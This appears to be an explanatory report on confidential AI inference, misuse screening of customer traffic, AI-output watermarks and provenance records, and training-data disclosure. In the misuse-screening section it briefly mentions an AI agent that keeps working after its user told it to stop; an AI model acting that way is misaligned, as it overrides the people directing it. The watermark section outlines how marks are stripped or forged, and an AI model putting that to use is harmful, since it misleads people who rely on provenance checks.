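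The second method, a zero-knowledge proof, can show without revealing a model's weights that the model produced a particular answer. The provider still reads the prompt, so the proof could replace attestation of the model but not the encrypted memory.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a related system that produces a proof for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one workstation GPU. Producing a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it covers, depending on the model and text length. A proof for a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents, and anyone can check it on one CPU core in under a minute. The model has to use whole-number arithmetic, which changes its behaviour somewhat. Its highest-ranked next token matched the original model's 86.3% of the time.

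Each of Sable's proofs reveals a little about the computation, so they are not zero-knowledge. About 20,000 of them would leak the weights, so the system suits open-weight models. Solberg also describes Anthropic's FlashProve, which hides the weights. It processes about 111 tokens a second on one H100 for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 401 billion parameters, but by default each proof checks only one token.

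These are large advances on zkLLM, an earlier system. zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of the much smaller Llama-2-7B, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). That paper's own scheme takes milliseconds but relies partly on assumptions about how models behave. Commercial use has barely started. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered zero-knowledge proofs of inference as a product.

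| Method | Does it hide the prompt from the provider? | What can the user check? | Cost in recent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE | Yes, if the hardware and software hold | Which code is running | About 1 to 18% of throughput, or up to 39% with standard software |
| Homomorphic encryption | Yes | Nothing about which model ran | 94.5 seconds to read 128 tokens |
| Proof of inference (Sable) | No | Which model produced the answer | 41 to 50 times the original computing time |

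Of the three, only a TEE is practical now for a hospital that wants a quick answer from a large model. Proofs could suit an auditor who checks a sample of answers. If proving a request took 50 times as much computation as answering it, proving one request in 1,000 would raise a provider's total computation by 5%.

### How many people use it

There is no public count of how much AI runs in TEEs. The best partial figure comes from OpenRouter, which handles roughly 25 trillion tokens a day. Miller estimates that providers using TEEs together handle at most 0.5% of those tokens, or about 125 billion a day.

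That small share followed rapid growth. In a December 2025 press release, the reseller OLLM (2025) said Phala had handled 1.34 billion tokens in one day through partners such as OpenRouter. By autumn 2026, OpenRouter alone was sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, about 30 to 56 times as much. That traffic fell to zero after the November breach, so most of a year's growth at Phala, one of the main sellers, had depended on a single reseller.

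OpenRouter isn't representative of the whole market. Many of its customers want low prices, and a bank that cares about secrecy might avoid any reseller. The 0.5% figure also excludes Apple's and Meta's private inference systems, which may carry far more traffic. It shows that TEEs are a niche among customers who can easily choose between providers.

ABI Research, a market research firm, says adoption of confidential computing is at an early stage and projects that sales will stay modest through 2026, because set-up is complex, few companies know the technology, and there are no ready-made products. In a later announcement, *Confidential Computing Expands from CPUs to GPUs, Containers, and Agentic AI*, the firm says the CPU version of the technology is closest to the mass market and sees strong momentum for GPUs, but it gives no sales figures.

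Surveys make confidential computing look much more widely used. *Unlocking the Future of Data Security* (Bues, 2025) reports that 75% of 600 organisations were using it, 18% in production and 57% in testing. In the 75% figure, a bank with one trial server counts as much as a bank that runs everything in TEEs. The Confidential Computing Consortium, which exists to promote the technology, sponsored the survey. All respondents worked with systems for confidential or regulated data, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary companies.

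The survey is more useful on the obstacles companies face, though the respondents are the same. When asked about the main difficulties, 84.5% named checking attestation, 74.7% named a lack of skilled staff, and only 21.3% named slower computing. A sponsor that wants to sell the technology might welcome the last figure, but it has little reason to exaggerate the first two.

Market forecasts deserve even less weight. ABI Research expects revenue to grow by 44% a year from 2024 to 2032, while GII Research's *Confidential Computing Market* forecasts 16.5%. Over eight years, the first rate multiplies revenue by about 18 and the second by 3.4. The two firms may be counting different products, since the industry disagrees about what qualifies as confidential computing. Both forecasts describe future sales, so neither can show that demand exists.

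### What spread HTTPS

Many sites also went years without HTTPS, which encrypts traffic between a browser and a website, even though it took little computing power. Netscape introduced it in the mid-1990s. When Google made it the default for Gmail in 2010, its engineers reported that the encryption used less than 1% of the servers' processing power. At the end of 2015, Firefox users still loaded only about 40% of pages over HTTPS.

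Much of the remaining expense and effort of encrypting a website came from certificates, which owners usually had to buy, install by hand and remember to renew. In December 2015 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, opened to the public with free certificates that software could install and renew automatically. From January 2017 Google's Chrome browser marked unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers as "Not secure", and from July 2018 it marked all unencrypted pages that way. By the end of 2018, more than three-quarters of pages loaded in Firefox used HTTPS. Google had also begun to favour encrypted sites slightly in its search results in 2014, so nobody can say exactly how much each change contributed to the use of HTTPS.

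Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are roughly where HTTPS was in 2010. Experts can keep the slowdown small, but other companies still have to set up attestation, publish the expected hashes and update them with every release by hand. Free software that automated these tasks would be the nearest equivalent to Let's Encrypt, which issues HTTPS certificates automatically and for free.

Browser security warnings would be harder to copy in AI apps. A browser can check a website's certificate without knowing anything about the site's code, but an app that checks attestation needs a list of hashes that someone has reviewed. Chrome also waited to warn users until site owners could remove the warning for free. If an AI app warned users about every server without a TEE today, the warning would appear so often that most people would soon ignore it.

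### What spread chip cards

Payment cards with chips produce a new code for each purchase, so a thief can't easily make a working copy of the card. Much of Europe adopted them years before the United States did. American shops at first had little reason to buy new terminals, because the shop would have paid for the terminal while the bank that issued the card usually bore the loss from a counterfeit.

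In October 2015 the card networks moved the loss from counterfeit purchases to whichever side, bank or shop, had not adopted chips. No law required shops to change, but a shop that expected to lose $2,000 a year to counterfeit purchases could now recover the price of a $500 terminal in three months. Visa counted about 392,000 American shops that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and around three million three years later. Petrol stations, whose pumps cost more to replace, got extensions until 2021. Thieves turned increasingly to online purchases, where the chip gives no protection.

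Caps on damages in AI service contracts often leave the customer with most of the loss from a leak. A large customer could ask for a contract that lifts the cap whenever the provider handles prompts outside an attested TEE. The provider would then have to weigh the cost of protection against the customer's losses as well as its own.

Stolen prompts would be harder to trace than card fraud, because their owner sees no sign of the theft, while a purchase made with a counterfeit card appears on a statement with the date, amount and shop name. Customers who wanted to enforce such a contract could plant secrets in their own prompts, as Dragos did in its test.

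## Whether private processing allows checks for misuse

AI developers store or read some of their customers' traffic to catch people who use models for cyberattacks, weapons or fraud. A developer that can't read the traffic loses that check. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to keep the check without having staff routinely see the text, by using software that looks for misuse automatically. Their announcements mostly cover who stores the text, who holds the keys and who may read it, and the protections they describe are weaker than those a working TEE would provide.

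### Why developers keep traffic

By default, OpenAI stores API prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Approved customers can get no-retention terms, but OpenAI's software still checks each request as it arrives.

Checking requests one at a time misses some kinds of misuse. In The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, OpenAI describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together reveal an attempted cyberattack. Anthropic makes the same point about espionage and extortion campaigns in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Anthropic also reports misuse by people who had stolen business customers' login details. In these cases the customer is a victim, and a change in the account's traffic may be the clearest sign of the theft. OpenAI also wants to catch misbehaving models, such as an agent that keeps working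 after its user has told it to stop.

For these reasons, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention on 9 June 2026 for its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even for customers who had no-retention terms. By default, no employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers may read it in some cases, such as when software has flagged it. A log they cannot alter records each access.

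Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 as a result, according to the education company DeepLearning.AI in *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, would not run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions. These refusals are better evidence of demand for privacy than a seller's forecast, because the customers gave up a leading model to keep their data private.

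### A screen inside the protected machine

Private inference makes it harder to check for misuse, because the developer isn't supposed to be able to read a prompt even while the model is answering it. One proposed solution is to run the misuse screen inside the trusted execution environment, next to the model. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's private infrastructure team, argues that confidential computing and attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access.

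1. *What enters.* The bank's computers check the server's attestation and send it encrypted prompts. Inside the TEE, the screen receives the readable prompt and the model's answer. To find patterns, it also needs earlier requests from the same account, which the system has to store in encrypted form. Apple's Private Cloud Compute rules this out, since its first requirement is to keep nothing after answering.

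2. *What the screen decides.* A classifier, which is a model that sorts text into categories, estimates whether the requests amount to misuse. If its score passes a threshold, the screen assigns a category, such as cyberattack, and a severity. It may also block the answer.

3. *What leaves.* Only the category, the severity and the account's identity go to the developer. With 16 categories and four levels of severity, there are 64 possible signals, so each carries at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits. A single letter of ordinary stored text takes eight.

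4. *Who can inspect it.* Outsiders can compare the attested hash with published code, but the developer has a reason to keep the classifier secret, since publishing it would help the people it is meant to catch. The developer could publish the code that handles the text and sends the signal, and let independent auditors examine the classifier in confidence.

5. *What happens after a flag.* The developer can suspend the account or ask the bank to investigate. The bank can read its own prompts and decide whether to share them in an appeal.

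The signal is too small for the screen to send out whole documents, but a single bit can still reveal a secret. If someone added a category for companies preparing to declare bankruptcy, one flag could tell the developer about the bank's plans. The choice of categories therefore matters as much as the size of the signal.

Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the problems still to solve. The design also depends on TEEs that researchers have repeatedly broken.

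### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The system extends OpenAI's automatic checks from single requests to patterns across related ones. The text stays either in storage the customer controls or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys the customer controls. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act.

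The Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reports that OpenAI began introducing Private Safety Processing in September, as the first part of a package whose second part is Private Inference. The system covers eligible business customers but not people on consumer ChatGPT plans, to whom OpenAI never offered zero retention.

The promise has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and staff review them, because US law requires providers to report such material. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, after written notice. It can then keep their text in encrypted logs that employees review only if the law requires it. It can instead let staff read what its classifiers flag if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

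Anthropic announced its answer on 1 September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, and iXBT reports that a beta version of the safeguards was open to business customers by late November. Automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including work on cyberattacks or biological weapons and the use of stolen login details. They send anything they flag to the customer, whose own staff investigate.

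Customers can separately choose to store the data themselves, hold the encryption keys, and make the review fully automatic. A bank that wants to be sure no Anthropic employee reads its flagged prompts therefore needs fully automatic review, even if it already stores the data and holds the keys.

| Arrangement | Where the text is kept | Who may read flagged text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Customer's storage | The customer |
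| OpenAI, private retention | OpenAI's servers, encrypted | Nobody at OpenAI, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI, safety retention | OpenAI | OpenAI staff |
| Anthropic, default for its most capable models | Anthropic or the cloud company | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with all options on | Customer's cloud account | The customer |

Until the new system is available, Anthropic lets eligible customers use its Fable models without data retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic says in *Covered Models* that it may change or withdraw this arrangement, and that its real-time classifiers still check all traffic.

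DeepLearning.AI's main criticism of both systems is that keeping text from a company's employees is different from keeping it from the company's software. The screening software has to decrypt the text to examine it, wherever the text is stored. A TEE could prevent that software from passing on more than the agreed signal, but neither announcement mentions one. DeepLearning.AI also complained that neither company had disclosed its exact criteria for misuse or published an independent audit. OpenAI has since released a technical white paper, which weakens the complaint about missing detail in its case.

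Customer-held keys allow a partial check for misuse. According to Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?*, the customer's cloud company logs every operation Anthropic performs with the key. The log can show a customer that Anthropic's software decrypted a file at 2 a.m., but not what the software did with the contents.

Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers about the design. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a risk center for large financial institutions helped define who holds the data and keys, and when a person may look at the data. Anthropic says customers wanted their own storage, keys and reviewers, and it doesn't list attested hardware among their requests. This supports the sceptics' view that large companies care about privacy but will accept cheaper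 ways of getting it.

### 111 false alarms for every true one

Misuse is rare, so even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one request in 100,000 is misuse, and the screen catches 90% of misuse but also flags 0.1% of innocent requests. In 100,000 requests, it would raise an average of 0.9 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so a flagged request would have less than a 1% chance of being misuse.

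A developer that handles 10 million such requests a day would get about 10,090 flags, of which 90 would be correct. If reading each flagged request took five minutes, checking them all would take about 105 people working eight hours a day. If nobody at the developer may read the text, the developer can see only the category and severity of each flag. Suspending every flagged account would mostly punish innocent customers.

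Customers can do this work more easily, because they may read their own text. A bank with 100,000 requests a day would get about 100 flags, or roughly one day's work for one employee. Customer review suits cases of misuse by a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen password. It doesn't work if the customer is the culprit, because the flags then go to the people responsible for the misuse. OpenAI still receives a category and severity in such a case. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify what, if anything, Anthropic learns from a flag.

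Looking at an account over time greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose an attacker sends 20 recognisable attack requests in a month and the screen flags about 18. An innocent account that sends 1,000 requests gets one false flag on average. If false flags were independent, its chance of getting ten or more would be about one in nine million. In practice they cluster, because a bank's security testers, for example, may send similar innocent requests every day. Even so, a month of flags is much better evidence than a single flag.

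A counter of past flags would be enough for this, without storing any text. But the screen might not flag any of the requests in OpenAI's example, because each looks like ordinary research on its own. To catch that kind of attack, the screen has to process the requests together, so someone has to store them.

The 0.1% error rate is invented, and the developers have not published a real one. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports Anthropic's statement that Fable 5's safeguards, which hand risky queries to a weaker model, activate in under 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct flags, and a session can contain many requests, so it does not give the error rate per request. The harm from a mistaken flag also depends on what the flag triggers. A biologist loses little by getting a weaker model's answer, but a hospital that loses access to its model may have to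 stop work that depends on it.

### A screen that can change

Privacy advocates fear that a developer or government could later expand a screen for cyberattacks to look for leaked documents, political organising or copyright infringement. Storing past conversations makes this worse, because a new rule can cover them as well as future ones. For private messaging, the EFF objects even to sending the text to a TEE, so a carefully limited screen would not satisfy it.

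Public code and a permanent log of changes help address the fear that a misuse classifier will be changed to look for something new, but only if they cover the whole screening system. New weights, a different threshold or a different written instruction can change what the classifier looks for without any change to the program around it. The log will show such a change only if the hash covers the weights, threshold and instructions as well as the program. Outsiders can then see that the classifier changed on a certain day, though they may need an auditor to find out how.

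Like Apple's log of releases, such a log deters secret changes but doesn't prevent them. Users may learn that the screen was widened only after they have sent it prompts, which they can't take back.

A stronger safeguard is to let customers veto changes to the misuse screen. The customer's key server could release the key to stored text only after attestation shows that the screen is a version the customer has approved. The developer would then need permission to apply a new rule to old conversations. But a developer that learned of a new kind of attack might have to wait weeks for thousands of customers to approve the update. It could use urgent updates without approval for a few days and publish them immediately, but customers would have no veto during that time.

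Safety teams have a different fear, that they will miss misuse spread across several customers, and public code does little to address it. Anthropic wants to compare activity across accounts, but if each company's text is stored separately under its own keys, a screen that runs separately for each company can't find a campaign that involves several of them. The developer could compare the limited signals from different customers, and three similar alerts in one week might justify an investigation. It would still miss a campaign that looks harmless within each company.

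A shared trusted execution environment (TEE) could examine many customers' text together and release only signals of possible misuse. This would restore much of the ability to detect misuse that safety teams lose under private processing. However, the TEE would need access to every participating customer's key, so one flaw in the hardware or the screening program could expose all their text. A bank that had insisted on its own storage to avoid that risk would have little reason to take part.

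## Whether marks on AI output survive and are read

Since August 2026 the EU has required AI companies to mark what their systems generate, though it doesn't require any of them to use a TEE. China introduced a similar marking rule a year earlier, and California's took effect on the same day as the EU's. Leading developers now mark much of their output, but in tests most platforms failed to pass the marks on to viewers, and few people look for them.

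### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect that AI made or altered it. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market by then got until 2 December 2026 to comply, a much shorter delay than the Digital Omnibus gave high-risk systems. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

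According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the exceptions cover tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplies, and systems used to detect or prosecute crime. The European Commission (2026) gives spelling and grammar correction as an example of standard editing. Organisations that publish AI output have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

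Article 50 requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published in June, describes how to meet this requirement. Signatories mark images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs with both digitally signed metadata and a hidden watermark. The watermark is a backup in case the more detailed metadata is lost. Plain text has nowhere to attach metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and passages of up to 200 tokens need no mark.

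Signatories must also offer a free detector, though they may restrict text detection to verified experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers. They must make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, notes that fact-checkers currently have to upload an image to each company's system in turn.

According to the European Commission (2026), about 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The code is weakest on social media, where it only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve the metadata on what people upload.

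California's AI Transparency Act applies to image, audio and video generators with more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment moved its start to August 2026 and added duties for large platforms from January 2027 and for makers of new cameras and phones from January 2028. China already requires platforms to check uploads for marks. They must label a post as AI-generated if they find AI metadata, and as suspected AI-generated if they find only traces of AI generation.

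| Rule | Content covered | Marks | What platforms must do | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Images, audio, video, text | Machine-readable marks, usually two under the code | Nothing specific to platforms | August 2026, or December for older systems |
| California AI Transparency Act | Images, audio, video | A hidden record, and the option of a visible label | From 2027, show origin records and not knowingly strip them | August 2026 |
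| China's labeling rules | Text, images, audio, video | A visible label and metadata | Check the metadata and label posts | September 2025 |

### One picture, from the generator to the feed

OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes the two marks that, since May, the company has put on images generated by ChatGPT. One is SynthID, a Google DeepMind watermark that changes pixels across the image too slightly for people to notice. The other is a C2PA record, which identifies OpenAI as the source and contains a hash of the finished image. OpenAI signs this record and attaches it to the file. OpenAI has to add the watermark first, because adding it later would change the pixels and the hash would no longer match.

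The user then removes a road sign in an editing program. A program that supports C2PA adds its own signed record of the edit. One that doesn't may drop the existing record, or leave it attached with a hash that no longer matches the image. The watermark probably survives because most of the pixels are unchanged.

When the user posts the picture, the platform usually saves a smaller, compressed copy. This new file contains the C2PA record only if the platform's engineers have arranged to carry it over. Many platforms have long removed metadata on purpose, because it can reveal where someone took a photograph. A screenshot loses the record too.

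SynthID usually survives these steps. Mynavi News' *AI生成コンテンツの“透かし”をWebで確認 Google「SynthID Detector」一般公開* (2026) reports that Google designed it to withstand filters, colour changes and compression such as JPEG, though heavy alteration can destroy it. A viewer who doubts the flooded street can upload the posted copy to a detector and learn that it came from OpenAI's tools, but won't learn about the edit to the road sign, which only the lost record described.

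C2PA has a partial remedy for files that lose their signed record. The developer can put a short identifier in the watermark and store the record in a database under that identifier. Anyone who finds a stripped copy can then look up its history, as long as someone keeps the database running.

### Removing and forging watermarks

Watermarks survive compression much more easily than deliberate attempts to remove them. In 2025, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo published UnMarker, an attack that requires no access to the detector or knowledge of the scheme. A watermark that survives cropping and compression has to be spread across the image as faint patterns, and UnMarker disrupts these patterns with little visible change to the picture. Against the most resistant scheme in their main tests, it cut detection to 43%. They also reported removing SynthID from 79% of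 images, which Google disputed. In a 2024 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, the winning team removed about 96% of the watermarks with little visible damage to the images.

A public detector makes such attacks easier, because an attacker can alter an image, check it, and repeat until the detector finds nothing. Wprost's *Sprawdzisz, czy zdjęcie stworzyła AI. Google udostępnia wszystkim SynthID Detector* reports that Google requires users to log in and limits each to about 10 checks a day, to hinder this kind of testing. The limit also slows legitimate users who have many images to check, such as a journalist with 200 pictures after an earthquake.

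Attackers can also put a watermark where it doesn't belong. Nikola Jovanović and colleagues at ETH Zurich showed in 2024 that they could learn enough about several text watermarks to write new text that carried them, for less than $50 in queries. Forging an image watermark may take no skill, since someone who wants to discredit a real photograph can ask a Google tool to change one trivial detail. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Opens Its SynthID Watermark Detector To The Public*, the detector then reports that the media "was made or edited with Google AI", the same result it gives for an entirely generated picture.

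### Why text is harder

The simplest text watermarks favour half the vocabulary at each word, which slightly distorts the model's writing. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that replaces only the source of randomness a model uses to pick among likely words.

SynthID-Text does this with a tournament. In a one-round version, the model draws two candidate words at random according to its usual probabilities. A secret key, combined with the preceding few words, gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1. The model uses the candidate with the higher score, or picks one at random if they tie. If the next word is equally likely to be "overcast" or "grey", the two draws differ half the time. The chosen word scores 1 in 75% of cases when the draws differ and 50% when they match. Overall, a watermarked word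 scores 1 in 62.5% of cases, compared with 50% for an unmarked word. Because the scores change with the preceding words, "grey" doesn't become more common in the text as a whole.

Now suppose one word has a 95% probability. The two draws differ less than 10% of the time, and the winner scores 1 in only 52.4% of cases. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked passages needs about 2,400 of these word choices to catch half the watermarked passages, compared with about 87 in the previous example. The real method uses more rounds and gets a stronger signal, but extra rounds don't help when only one word is right. Anthropic's example is the word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called *Principia*". For the same reason, factual text and computer code carry less of the watermark than essays do, and a proofread document may carry almost none.

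OpenAI released its text watermark, textGrain, in October. Desmarais reports the company's tests in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules*. The tests used a detector set to flag 1% of unmarked passages. It caught about 80% of 200-token watermarked answers and 95% of 400-token ones. In another test, it caught 92% of unedited 400-token passages. Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut that to 66%, and replacing up to 25% cut it to 17%.

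Detection falls so steeply because one changed word disturbs several scores. If each score depends on a word and the four before it, all five must be intact for the score to count. After random changes to 10% of the words, 59% of the scores (0.9⁵) still count. After changes to 25%, only 24% do. Alexander Cui of GPTZero, which sells a rival kind of AI detector, says in Tom's Guide's *Claude is watermarking every response* that the watermark generally doesn't survive having another model rewrite the whole text.

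A student who cheats can therefore avoid detection with a few minutes' work. Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 answers of 400 tokens each, and 100 of them come from ChatGPT with a quarter of the words changed. The detector would flag 17 of those 100 and 9 of the 900 honest answers, so about a third of the flagged answers would be honest. The think tank Brookings also judges that a 1% false positive rate is unlikely to be good enough for education.

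The companies have been cautious about watermarking text. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), OpenAI calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations and gives researchers first access to the detector. Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026) reports that OpenAI let developers opt in to the watermark in October and planned to mark ChatGPT's text in the EU within weeks. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to restrict the watermark to Europe. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic commits to marking output from every model it has launched in the EU since 2 August, and it is adding the watermark to older models.

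Anthropic says it marks text to comply with the AI Act. This is strong evidence that law creates the demand for marks, at least for text, where few users had asked for them. OpenAI's work on images is weaker evidence, since it began attaching C2PA records to them in 2024, well before the law required it.

### What platforms do with the marks

In October 2025 the Washington Post made a fake video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which attached a C2PA record to it. The newspaper uploaded the video to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and they had to open the description to see this. Several of the platforms belonged to companies that had joined the coalition behind C2PA.

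The same month, Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported a larger test. It posted more than 500 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which labelled about 30% of them. Google and Meta failed to label some that came from their own generators.

Platforms have reasons to hesitate before labelling AI content. In 2024 Meta began putting "Made with AI" on pictures whose metadata mentioned AI, and photographers complained that it was labelling real photographs they had only retouched. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" within months. A label can also make a post less attractive, which matters to platforms because they earn money from attention.

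Both tests came before the new duties in Europe and California, so they show how platforms behaved when reading the marks was voluntary. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) notes that European law still leaves it unclear whether the generator's provider, the platform or someone else is liable if someone strips the marks from a deepfake and spreads it. California's duty on platforms is more direct, and repeating the Post's test after that duty starts in January would show whether the law changes how platforms behave.

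### Who checks

Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public on 7 October 2026. Until then, only journalists, researchers and other professionals could apply to use it. It checks images, video and audio, but not text, for watermarks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple due to join.

According to Google figures reported in the Free Press Journal's *Google Opens SynthID Detector To All*, the company has watermarked more than 180 billion images and videos, and people make over a million checks a day through Search, Chrome and the Gemini app. At a million a day, checking each marked item once would take about 490 years. Most items, such as a birthday card with a cartoon dog, don't need checking because they deceive no one. But the figures suggest that marking has grown much faster than checking, and that most people will learn what the marks show only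 if platforms read them automatically.

Even if only a few people check for marks, they can tell many others what they find. After American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, a picture spread that appeared to show him between two US agents. WIRED used Gemini to check the picture, found a SynthID watermark, and reported that the picture was fake. Whoever made it had evidently not tried to avoid generators that mark their output.

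### What a label does to belief

Experiments on labels give mixed results. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the US and Britain. Participants rated headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. The effect was about a third as large as that of the label "false". Participants seemed to assume that AI had produced the whole article without supervision. Many readers take a label about how something was made as a comment on whether it is true.

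People can believe a label and still be influenced by the content it marks. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford had about 1,600 Americans read AI-written messages about public policy, which shifted their opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average. Telling readers that AI had written the messages changed what they believed about the author but had no significant effect on persuasion. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky found something similar with video. Many people who were warned that a filmed confession was a deepfake, and who believed the warning, still relied on the confession when judging guilt.

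Labels can also affect how people judge posts without them. In 2020 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false headlines had a warning, people rated false headlines without one as more accurate than they otherwise would have. If most AI pictures had a label, a fake without one might similarly gain credibility. A platform that labels 30% of AI posts could therefore do harm as well as good.

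### Generators that don't mark their output

The main objection to marking is that people who want to deceive will use a generator that doesn't mark its output. Neither Midjourney nor xAI is listed as a signatory to the code's section for providers, though Article 50 binds them if they serve Europeans. A criminal can also run an open-weight model at home. Users of the first public version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, could switch off its watermark by deleting one line of code.

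A text watermark like SynthID-Text acts when the software picks the next word, and anyone who runs an open-weight model controls that software. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* announced in 2024 that developers could add the method to their own models, but users can turn it off. Researchers can instead train a watermark into the weights, though further training can erase it.

WITNESS (2026), a group that helps people document human rights abuses on video, asked the drafters of the EU code to strengthen its requirements for open-weight models. The final code only encourages model developers to build in a watermark, and open-source developers need only tell users in the documentation not to remove the metadata. California goes further. From January 2027, it bars model-sharing websites from knowingly offering generators that don't add the required marks, though this won't affect copies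 people have already downloaded.

In the earlier insurer example, staff accepted 990 photographs of dented cars, of which 90, or one in 11, were fake. If the insurer could detect a watermark in 60 of those fakes, 30 would remain among 930 photographs, or one in 31. But once fraudsters learned about the check, many would switch to a generator that doesn't add watermarks. If the insurer then caught only 10 fakes, about one in 12 of the remaining photographs would be fake, hardly better than before. The value of marks on AI output therefore depends on how many deceivers remain careless about avoiding them.

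### Proving that a photograph is real

Supporters of provenance reply that it may be more useful to prove that genuine material is genuine. The insurer could require customers to take photographs in an app that immediately signs them with a key stored in the phone. Switching generators wouldn't help a fraudster, because the fake would still lack a valid signature. They would have to extract the key, fool the app, or photograph a fake on a screen. Honest customers have a reason to cooperate with this scheme because they want their claims paid, whereas marking AI output fails if a deceiver removes the mark.

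More cameras and phones can now attach signed records of origin to their pictures. Leica sold the first camera with C2PA, a standard for these records, in 2023. Since 2025, Google's Pixel 10 phones have attached a record to every picture taken with their own camera app. From 2028, California will require makers of new cameras and phones to offer such records.

In August 2025 Nikon added C2PA signing to a professional camera, the Z6III. Within weeks a photographer, Adam Horshack, found a way around it. The camera could combine several exposures into one picture, and it accepted an image from elsewhere as one of them. It then signed the result as its own photograph, even when the image came from an AI generator.

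Nikon suspended the service in September and revoked every certificate it had issued. The camera had signed something it should have rejected, though nobody had stolen a key or broken the signature scheme. Because a signature couldn't show which photographers had used the trick, genuine pictures taken before the revocation also lost their value as proof. Nikon could withdraw its certificates quickly, but Google has no comparable way to replace a broken watermark in billions of pictures that people have already copied.

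Signing real photographs can also endanger the people who take them. Someone who films police violence may not want a record that leads back to them. WITNESS complained that the draft code gave no explicit privacy guidance for signed metadata, and that companies disagree about which metadata counts as personal data. The final version encourages signatories to leave out sensitive information. Google's phones address part of the problem by using a different key for each picture, so that strangers can't link two pictures to the same phone.

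A signed original also helps against people who dismiss real evidence as fake. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this tactic on more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation regained some support when voters had read about it, but not when they had seen it on video. Most of the experiments took place before convincing fake video was easy to make, so video's protection may have weakened since. Signed recordings could restore some of that protection, but witnesses whose older phones can't sign recordings would be worse off than today if newsrooms and courts came to expect a signature.

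## Whether a developer can prove what a model was trained on

A trained model contains no list of the files it learned from, so outsiders depend on what the developer recorded during training and agrees to show them. Most leading developers now publish a description of their training data, largely because the EU can fine those that don't. Proof that an outsider can check is much rarer. Researchers have produced it for models of up to about two billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, and neither the EU nor California requires it.

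### Who wants the records

The largest bill so far came from a copyright case. On 20 July 2026 a federal judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and that rights holders have claimed about 91% of them. In June 2025 another judge in the case had ruled that training on books was fair use, an exception in US copyright law, but that downloading and keeping pirated copies was not. According to the L.A. Times' *Judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026), that judge also accepted Anthropic's practice of buying and scanning printed books. On this reasoning, a developer's liability can depend on whether it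 kept records of how it obtained its copies.

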